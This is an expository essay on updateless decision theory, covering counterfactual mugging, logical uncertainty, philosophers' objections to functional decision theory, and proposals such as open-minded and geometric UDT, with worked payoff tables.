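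The trade-off can also lead to conflict between agents. In a game of chicken, a driver who learns that the other will go straight has a reason to swerve, and can learn this just by thinking about the other's incentives. Each driver may therefore want to commit to going straight before thinking further, and if both do, they crash. Soto thought it less likely than not that most superintelligent AI systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

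Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognize updatelessness in this picture of an agent afraid of information. When an updateless agent learns something, it reacts as its past self would have wanted it to react to that information. It never has to remain ignorant unless somebody specifically punishes it for knowing something.

He is right about an agent whose starting beliefs are good enough to determine how it should react. Such an agent can choose its strategy, then calculate the digit of π, find that it is even, and pay as planned. But Soto's problem concerns agents whose past selves had poor beliefs, so those past selves' wishes are a poor guide. Improving those beliefs takes calculation, which may reveal the information that the agent was supposed to plan for.

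### Counterfactual mugging with evidence

The information an agent should use may depend partly on what Omega takes into account. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Omega tosses the coin several times in front of the agent before the toss that counts. If the final toss is heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it is tails, Omega may pay the agent $100, depending on how it expects the agent would have responded to heads.

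In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would do after the demonstration tosses that it actually saw. Let q be the chance of heads given those tosses. Paying is then worth

100 × (1 − q) − 10 × q

on average, so the agent should pay if q is below 10/11 and refuse if it is above.

In the other version, Omega considers everything the agent might have seen. It pays the $100 with a probability equal to the total probability that the agent would hand over $10, summed over all possible demonstrations. Deciding to pay after one particular demonstration therefore raises Omega's probability of paying by the prior probability of that demonstration, whatever it suggests about the coin. Before any tosses, tails has probability ½, so whenever the demonstration turns up, paying is worth

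50 − 10 × q

This is positive for every q, so the agent should always pay. After k heads in n demonstration tosses, q is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which gives these values:

| Demonstration | Chance of heads next | Value of paying if Omega uses the demonstration | Value of paying if Omega ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | $45.00 | $45.00 |
| 5 heads in 5 tosses | 6/7 | $5.71 | $41.43 |
| 9 heads in 9 tosses | 10/11 | $0 | $40.91 |
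| 20 heads in 20 tosses | 21/22 | −$5.00 | $40.45 |

After 20 heads, the agent should refuse an Omega that uses the demonstration and pay an Omega that ignores it. In both versions the agent follows UDT 1.1 with the same prior and never discards a world. When Omega uses the evidence, the best strategy is for the agent to use it too, and an agent that updates would estimate the coin's bias in the same way.

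The general condition, which Dai's urn example relies on, is that the agent's response to one observation must have a negligible effect on what happens after other observations and on how likely each observation is. If someone could extend this result to mathematics, an agent would use its later, better calculations unless it had a specific reason not to, and a terrible starting point would do much less harm.

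Nobody has shown how to extend updateless decision theory to uncertainty about mathematics. One obstacle is that it isn't clear what a mathematical observation is. A list of newly learned facts doesn't fully capture how an agent's knowledge changes as it thinks, because that knowledge also depends on which inferences the agent has had time to make. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's entire state of belief as the observation. But at any time a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any statement in that set, so the agent would have no probability for its own observation.

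In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat suggested adding rules for beliefs about such long statements, so that the inductor's changes of mind again count as Bayesian updates. To compare actions, the agent also needs sensible beliefs about what follows from responding to each state of belief in a given way. Soto proposed requiring an agent that believes a general rule to believe every instance of it, however long. Demski and colleagues conjecture that conditions of this kind would be enough to adapt UDT 1.0 and obtain a better tiling theorem. Demski and Soto had earlier worked out a version of UDT for logical induction, but Demski and colleagues say it is not very good.

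### Local rules that learn

Another approach is to look for a local rule that comes reasonably close to the best whole strategy, rather than for that strategy itself. *UDT1.01* (2024), by the pseudonymous Diffractor, is a series of posts meant to adapt UDT in this way to agents with limited computing power. Diffractor planned ten posts and promised the algorithm in the eighth, but the index lists only five.

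Besides having a huge number of strategies to consider, UDT 1.1 needs to know how the world would respond to each one. In the opening post of *UDT1.01*, Diffractor complains that theorists put this information into the prior without saying where it comes from. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps, Diffractor's formula gives about 2^1035 numbers for a typical environment, a count with 312 digits. No agent could learn so much from experience. Some environments are also impossible to prepare for, such as one that rewards a single arbitrary strategy and punishes every other.

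Diffractor therefore restricted the environments. In the simplest case, the effect of each response on the probability of the next observation doesn't depend on the agent's other responses. An environment of this kind takes only about 4 million numbers to describe in the ten-step example. The restriction isn't enough to make separate choices optimal, as a game with a monster shows. The agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight the monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with the same probability p that the agent fights. The agent's expected utility is

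0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

which is greatest at p = ¼, where it is 9/16.

Under Diffractor's rule, the agent estimates its own probability of fighting, and fights if it judges that fighting slightly more often would help. It therefore fights when its estimate is below ¼ and takes the safe reward when its estimate is above ¼. A logical inductor that predicts this agent can't become certain either way, so its estimate should hover around ¼. The agent then fights about a quarter of the time without tossing a coin or comparing whole strategies.

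Such a rule leads at best to a locally optimal strategy. Diffractor expected this to be good enough in practice because an agent can improve in so many directions. Experiments by Tewolde and colleagues partly support this, since similar methods did well on structured problems but worse on some random ones.

The series also gives a rough way to tell when an agent would still be following its early mistakes, which is to compare the probability of the agent's present situation with how much its choice there influences events at the start. If the situation has a probability of 0.01 and the choice shifts the probability of an early event by 0.03, the effect on the past will tend to dominate. If the situation has a probability of 0.2 and the shift is the same, making the present go well will matter more. A good design would make the effect on the past dominate less and less often as the agent gains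 experience.

Even so, no agent can plan how to respond to everything. Diffractor distinguished between observations that an agent can plan a response to in advance and those it makes while working out the plan, such as the result of estimating a strategy's expected utility. The agent could add these results to its table of planned responses, but filling in the larger table would require further calculations, whose results it also hadn't planned for. Policy selection has the same limitation, because the calculations up to step m determine the strategy, and no strategy specified how to respond to their results.

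Instead of a complete plan, Diffractor asked that an agent never regret its ability to think. The agent shouldn't do worse by using its unplanned calculations than by committing to an action and ignoring them. Dai's second player fails this test because it would have done better by committing to answer cooperation with cooperation. According to Diffractor, UDT1.01 passes under strong assumptions. In any situation the agent could plan for, relying a little more on UDT1.01 then helps at least as much as relying a little more on any other way of using the calculations. But Diffractor couldn't simply plug a logical inductor into the algorithm, and was still somewhat confused, according to *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, about when an agent should defer to its past self and when it should leave a decision to its future self.

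## Whether the strategy should govern an agent that has learned more

Suppose an agent has none of these difficulties with mathematics. Omega's coin is ordinary, the agent gives heads and tails equal weight, and it can see that paying is the best strategy. The coin then lands heads. The agent knows that it will have nothing if it pays and $100 if it refuses. Critics of updateless reasoning ask why the agent should still care which strategy was best across both outcomes.

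### The philosophers' objections

Academic philosophers have mostly aimed their objections at functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, say that an agent following this theory considers which output of its decision function, rather than which physical act, would give the best outcome. The main argument for the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), *Functional Decision Theory*, is that agents who follow it end up with more utility.

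The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, disagrees in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He imagines a blackmailer who demands one dollar from someone with a ruinous secret. The blackmailer predicts extremely well, though not infallibly, who will pay, and the victim is certain never to face a similar choice again. The theory recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz calls this advice insane, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for someone who has already received the threat.

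Refusing can look like a good bet in advance. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, and the blackmailer threatens only one refuser in ten million. A disposition to refuse then costs ten cents on average, compared with about a dollar for a disposition to pay. But the rare refuser who receives the threat knows that refusing means losing $1 million to save a dollar.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case with higher stakes. An agent, the last person in the universe, must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she had predicted "right". According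 to MacAskill, an agent following functional decision theory would take the left box, even though it can see the bomb.

UDT also recommends taking the left box, unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. By the prior, an agent disposed to take the left box dies in one game out of 10²⁴ and otherwise pays nothing, while an agent disposed to take the right box almost always pays $100.

MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs is that an agent who is certain what each act will bring should choose the act that brings the most. The instance that sees heads is in this position, so by this principle it should refuse Omega. The principle is very plausible, but anyone who accepts it has already rejected UDT. Schwarz concedes a similar problem with his own example, where he thinks neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

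In the comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski compared the agent facing the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one, loses, and complains that the bet now looks irrational. But unlike the gambler, who has already lost, the agent can still take the other box. A defender of UDT has to say that it shouldn't, because an agent that would take the other box could never have had such good odds.

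The example also depends on what the simulation sees. Another commenter pointed out that if the simulated agent sees no bomb, its response to a bomb doesn't affect the prediction, and UDT recommends taking the right box after all. If the simulated agent sees a bomb, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real person. A person who cares only about "me" would reason that the choice makes no difference to a simulation about to end, but that taking the left box would burn a real person. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks histories of the world and doesn't mark anybody in them as "me". The commenter thought this mattered little for designing AI but was a real problem for humans, who may well have such values.

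Schwarz also doubted that followers of functional decision theory do better. Once the threat has arrived, people who pay do better than people who refuse. Refusers do better only if the comparison includes the threats they never received. Schwarz thinks it reasonable to include them, as an engineer would when choosing what to build, but then which agents do better depends on the environment. Somebody might reward causal agents and punish followers of functional decision theory. UDT's defenders exclude such environments as unfair, and the tiling theorems rely on a fairness assumption of this kind.

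In another case, which involves no punishment, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he might not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under the theory he should have children. But he already exists, so he will live a worse life than someone following causal decision theory would in his place.

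MacAskill also questioned whether the theory has definite implications. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English two, without running anything like the agent's algorithm. Even if the predictor does run a simulation, he thought there was no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might display a minus sign wherever ours doesn't, and omit it wherever ours does. It computes the same function as ours only if its users read the sign the other way round. Demski accepted that this is a serious problem for functional decision theory, but thought that causal decision theory must eventually face it too, since a complete physical description of the world is also mathematics.

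### One question or two

On one view, both sides of the dispute are right about different things. UDT ranks strategies, while causal and evidential decision theory rank acts, and the best act after the coin lands heads may not be part of the best strategy. Demski attributes this view to MacAskill and, based on conversation, to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann. He sees a similar idea in Cole Wyeth's proposal to study actions, policies and agents in three separate fields.

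MacAskill's own text supports only part of this. He separates a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, from a decision procedure, which people use to choose. He proposes judging acts, characters and rules each by their expected utility, so defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. But he doesn't concede that functional decision theory is the best decision procedure. He argues that the best procedure for a real person consists mostly of rough rules of thumb and depends on facts about the world, such as whether anyone burns followers of a particular theory at the stake. He also still calls the cooperator's act irrational.

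In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (2021), Schwarz gives a reason for keeping the questions apart, discussing an example by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. A reliable predictor has put $100 in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box. A second box is visibly empty. The agent takes one box or both, and then bets on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

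| Plan | If the prediction was "one box" | If it was "both" | If the prediction matches the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 | $125 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 | −$25 |

On Schwarz's preferred version of causal decision theory, an agent that makes the two choices in turn takes one box and bets "right", but it can see beforehand that, if the prediction was "one box", taking both and betting "wrong" would pay $50 more. Schwarz denies that this is a fault, on the grounds that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices like someone else's. Nobody expects two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma to reach the best joint outcome just because each can see what it is.

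UDT doesn't produce this mismatch, because it lets the prediction vary with the strategy and so uses the last column of the table. The best strategy in that column consists of the two choices Schwarz recommends. But his point about control still applies to Omega's game. The instance that sees heads controls whether $100 changes hands, but on his view it controls nothing that happens on tails.

On Nesov's account, logical dependence gives the instance some control over the tails world. But an evidential agent can accept this and still refuse after the coin lands heads, so the instance also needs a reason to keep giving weight to the tails world.

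Demski argued in reply to MacAskill that the levels can't stay separate. If a causal or evidential agent could choose a decision procedure for future problems, it would often choose something like functional decision theory over its own, while an agent that already follows functional decision theory would keep it. Schwarz thinks this shows only that the agent would like to control its later choices, which it can't do.

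### What an agent can be put into

In 2026 Demski wrote a longer reply, with friends in mind who were not yet convinced of UDT. He wanted to show that even someone who doesn't accept UDT should reject the compromise. The reply first argues that the compromise relies on a poor definition of a decision problem, and it ends with the objection he considers most important.

Philosophers usually describe a decision problem in terms of an agent's beliefs, desires and available actions at one moment. Demski calls this a decision point and thinks it suits someone giving advice. A designer needs a fuller description, in which the problem is a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world and a utility. The function may call the procedure several times, at several decision points, but it can't read the procedure's code. Dai's world programs have much the same form.

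One can check whether a given agent could ever be in the situation a decision problem describes. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Causal decision theory recommends smoking. But an agent that knows it follows this theory will smoke with or without the lesion, so the statistics linking smoking to cancer don't hold for agents like it. If the problem gives the agent those statistics as beliefs about itself, the agent is evaluated on a choice it made from false beliefs. Demski calls a problem calibrated for an agent when the beliefs it supplies match what happens when that agent faces it.

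His other main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The agent sees that the large box is empty and the small one contains money. Causal and evidential decision theory recommend taking the money, but UDT recommends leaving it, because Omega fills the large box for agents that would leave the small one even if they saw the large one empty. A reader objected that Omega might instead consider what the agent would do if it saw the large box full, and Demski's notes allow for both versions. With $1,000 in the small box, $1,000,000 available for the large one and a perfect predictor, the strategies compare as follows.

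| Response to an empty large box | Response to a full large box | Omega considers the response to "empty" | Omega considers the response to "full" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the small box | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Take the small box | Leave the small box | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Leave the small box | Take both | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

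When Omega considers how an agent would respond to seeing the large box empty, an agent that would leave the small box never sees the large one empty, so it never has to make the sacrifice. Demski regards this problem as legitimate, since one can work out what happens to any procedure placed in it. The agent's beliefs are also accurate whenever it really sees what it seems to see. If a procedure can't end up in some bad situation, he usually counts that in its favour, because nobody can then complain about how it behaves there.

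This is a good answer to someone who imagines the UDT agent looking at an empty box, but it doesn't help with counterfactual mugging, where half of all paying agents do see heads and lose $100. To defend paying there, Demski has to judge procedures by their average performance over the whole problem. MacAskill could accept the new definition, agree that UDT has the best average, and say that this is a fact about procedures.

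Much also depends on how strict the calibration standard is. A looser standard lets Omega ask the procedure how it would respond to something it never observes. A stricter one requires accurate beliefs even inside Omega's hypothetical, so the imagined agent knows only that the box appears to be full. That agent has to consider that it might be imaginary, and an agent that updates can then often choose correctly too. Demski prefers the looser standard because it seems to cover more problems, though he could imagine the two being equally general.

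Either standard excludes agents that are badly wrong about their situation. David Lewis, an early defender of causal decision theory, thought a theory should still advise people who lack self-knowledge. Demski replies that a designer doesn't build in flaws on purpose. He grants that real agents can be deeply mistaken, but would give up calibration only for a more realistic account of what agents can learn.

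He also concedes that UDT needs the agent's original prior, which its rivals do without. For each problem that meets the looser standard, some procedure is optimal under UDT, but no single procedure is optimal for all of them. The problem calls the procedure at a decision point without supplying the prior. Two agents that have both seen heads may now have the same beliefs, even though one originally gave tails a weight of 1/2 and the other 1/200. At the stakes in Dai's version, the first should pay under UDT and the second should refuse, so the procedure must already contain the prior. An evidential agent needs only its current beliefs and desires, and a causal agent also needs causal information.

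Demski's last argument concerns what makes several decisions the decisions of one agent. We regard a shark as an agent because so many of its parts serve common purposes. Its skin helps it glide, and its heart pumps its blood. Good advice to an agent shouldn't set its parts against each other. Advice to update can do this, because before the toss the agent would pay to stop its later self from refusing.

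Demski suggests making the principle exact by requiring that no alternative be better for some decision points and worse for none. This still allows an agent to refuse Omega, since paying is better on tails but $100 worse on heads. Demski accepts that result. An agent may care only about utility in the real world, and Demski then treats its uncertainty about the coin as uncertainty about what it cares about. He says this account isn't fully worked out. As it stands, the argument supports paying only if the agent's purpose already covers both outcomes, as Nesov assumes and the critics deny.

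### An agent that only wants to act rightly

McAllister had proposed a way to avoid this assumption in 2010. He found it easy to see why somebody would build an agent that pays Omega, but hard to imagine what such an agent could be thinking as it handed over the money. He described three possibilities:

- It regards all the possible worlds as equally real and acts in all of them at once, which McAllister took to be roughly Dai's view.
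- It believes that only one world is actual, but still cares about the others and is glad that it would have received $10,000 on tails.
- It cares only about the actual world, and there only about whether its act is right, meaning that the act scores highest on a fixed measure built into it.

McAllister wanted to develop the third. The measure still uses the old weights for heads and tails, but the agent no longer treats them as probabilities. It can fully believe that tails never happened, and it pays because all it wants is to do the right thing, which is to pay. In that sense Omega can't truly mug the agent, since it gives up money but gets everything it cares about. McAllister offered this account as a way of understanding UDT agents and didn't claim that the theory was mistaken. After criticism from Nesov, he limited the account to preferences that split into a weight and a utility for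 each world.

The redescription answers the philosophers' objections surprisingly well. For an agent with this desire, paying has the highest certain payoff, so Guaranteed Payoffs recommends it. Schwarz had suggested much the same approach to blackmail. He would give an agent pride, so that it would rather ruin the blackmailer than submit, and let it follow causal decision theory. McAllister's agent also combines an unusual desire with an ordinary decision theory.

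But Schwarz's designer chooses the desire because it will be useful, and somebody likewise has to choose McAllister's measure. An engineer who will receive the agent's earnings has good reason to weight heads and tails equally. The agent has no such reason. Its measure still gives half the weight to a world it knows is unreal, and the only justification is that this served its builder, which a human being could not say. The redescription therefore explains how an instance could willingly pay without holding strange beliefs, but it leaves open whether the instance should have that measure.

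McAllister's account also shares a weakness with Nesov's. McAllister acknowledges that whatever his agent does will turn out to have maximised its utility, so the measure can't be one we infer from its behaviour.

### Changing the prior without updating

If the problem is that the measure is fixed, one could let the agent revise it for good reasons while still ignoring the mere fact that the coin fell heads. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) proposed this in *Open-minded updatelessness* for agents that discover possibilities they had never thought of. They worried that AI systems might rush into commitments before considering everything relevant. A "closed-minded" agent keeps to its plan despite such discoveries, while an "open-minded" one asks what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it has now thought of, and follows the best strategy by that prior.

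In one example, Alice plays chicken against a predictor who moves first and whose best response depends on what she will do. She gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. She plans never to swerve, expecting the predictor to foresee this and give way. Then the predictor drives straight at her, and she realises for the first time that some predictors are crazy and never swerve. Let p be the probability she thinks she should have given to this possibility. The policy of never swerving had an expected payoff of −10p. The policy of swerving when the predictor drives straight had a payoff of −1, because even a normal predictor would have foreseen it and driven straight. She should therefore swerve if p is above 1/10.

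The method corrects a bad starting point, but the agent remains updateless. If Alice decides that p should have been 0.05, she keeps to her plan, which was worth −0.5. Yet a normal predictor would have foreseen that she would do so and swerved, so she can work out that this predictor is crazy and that she is about to crash. MacAskill's objection applies to her as much as to the agent that takes the bomb.

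Open-minded agents can also be exploited. If Alice would set p at 1/2, a normal predictor can drive straight on purpose, to make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the best strategy by its revised prior, and they prefer following the best strategy. In the discussion of their post, they argued that revoking a commitment in this way doesn't give up expected value, because the new plan would have been best by the prior the agent now thinks it should have had. They leave open how to choose that prior.

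Demski defended a more permissive version in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). He imagines that Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, always referring to the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have handed over the money. If utility is linear in money, UDT recommends paying forever, but many people who would pay once will feel foolish by the hundredth week.

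His second example, about learning, supposes that the prior gave a 50% chance to Lizard World, whose inhabitants greatly reward agents for updating everywhere else. If the reward is $10,000, it adds $5,000 to the prior value of refusing Omega on Earth, while paying Omega adds only half of $4,950. The agent therefore refuses, and no amount of experience on Earth changes this, because refusing is still the best strategy by the prior. Agents need broad priors to learn about unfamiliar worlds, and a broad prior will include many worlds like Lizard World.

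Demski considers a rule he calls Eventual Learning. The agent always follows UDT using beliefs updated on part of what it has observed, and this part grows without limit. For example, an agent might always judge strategies by the beliefs it had a year ago. It would pay the weekly Omega for a year, losing $5,200, and then stop. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the agent would keep paying, because under its year-old beliefs each new coin would still be equally likely to land either way.

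This agent gives up dynamic consistency. At the start, it can foresee that it will later stop paying, and it expects each further week of payments to be worth $4,950, so it has a reason to bind itself to keep paying. Demski replied that nobody had shown that UDT avoids wanting to change itself either. He and his colleagues later published a tiling theorem for UDT 1.1, which weakens this reply. But in that theorem the agent judges every alternative by its own prior, so the result doesn't show whether the prior is any good.

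Demski's better argument is that an agent can rationally trust beliefs it doesn't yet have. Alice, for example, may think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are. Demski then imagines designers who know exactly what humans value but are unsure which of two priors is the human one. They would want their AI to find out which is right and use it, rather than compromise between the two forever. He thinks we are in the same position toward ourselves, since we are still learning which prior we endorse.

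Nesov's view assumes that an agent has a preference, including a prior, that observation doesn't change. Demski's argument suggests that humans, and agents built to serve them, can't yet have such a preference. Demski didn't endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality. Eventual Learning also requires an agent to update on every observation sooner or later, including observations that don't show its prior was wrong, such as the result of a fair coin toss.

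### A bargain among hypotheses

A different remedy is to give up the single prior. Demski's 2024 essay sketches this with an agent that starts with $500 and meets the repeating Omega five times. The agent treats the two possible outcomes of the toss as parties to a bargain and maximises the product of the amounts it ends up with in each.

| Payments | Wealth if Omega pays | Wealth if Omega asks | Average | Product |
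|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the average pays all five times. The bargaining agent pays twice, because each further payment takes a larger share of what the losing side has left.

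The rule comes from Nash bargaining, a standard method for two parties who want to cooperate. As *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025) explains, each party first works out its fallback, the best it could do alone, and they discard any agreement that leaves either worse off than its fallback. They then choose the remaining agreement with the largest product of gains. The table assumes both fallbacks are zero.

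Demski turned the sketch into a definite proposal in *Geometric UDT* (2025). The agent divides its prior into hypotheses, and the fallback for each is what the agent would get under it by updating in the ordinary way. The agent then chooses the strategy that maximises the product of the gains over these fallbacks. This limits how much the agent will sacrifice under one hypothesis for gains under another. If an imaginary world rewarded people for burning money on Earth, the agent wouldn't burn any unless Earth got something in return, since Earth would otherwise fall below its fallback. The lizards seem harder to deal with, because they reward updating itself and the fallback already gives them what they want.

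In the discussion of his proposal, Demski argued that the bargain is better by the agent's true values, whatever they turn out to be. His example is an agent that might care about rainbows or about puppies. In the world where it cares about rainbows, it could make ten rainbows or twenty puppies. In the world where it cares about puppies, it could make ten puppies or twenty rainbows. If it learns which it cares about and acts on that, it gets ten of what it wants. If it instead makes puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, it gets twenty of what it wants in either case, counting both worlds. But all twenty are in the world that isn't actual, so the exchange appeals only to an agent that cares about that world too.

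Because the fallback is no longer zero, the proposal treats Omega's original offer differently from the table. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, updating leaves each with $100, and paying would leave heads with nothing. Demski had already noticed that the side that benefits has nothing to offer in return, so no bargain is possible. A bargain becomes possible if a second Omega makes the reverse offer, asking for $100 on tails and rewarding payment on heads, because paying both gains each side $9,900.

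A single prior fixes how the agent trades off outcomes in one world against outcomes in another. The proposal gives this up and instead requires a way to divide the prior into hypotheses. Different divisions can produce opposite behaviour. An agent that puts both outcomes of the toss into one hypothesis, "Omega's coin is fair", pays $100 when it sees heads, while an agent that puts them into separate hypotheses keeps the money. The method is ordinary UDT if there is only one hypothesis, but the agent's behaviour can become completely updateful if there is a separate hypothesis for everything it might learn.
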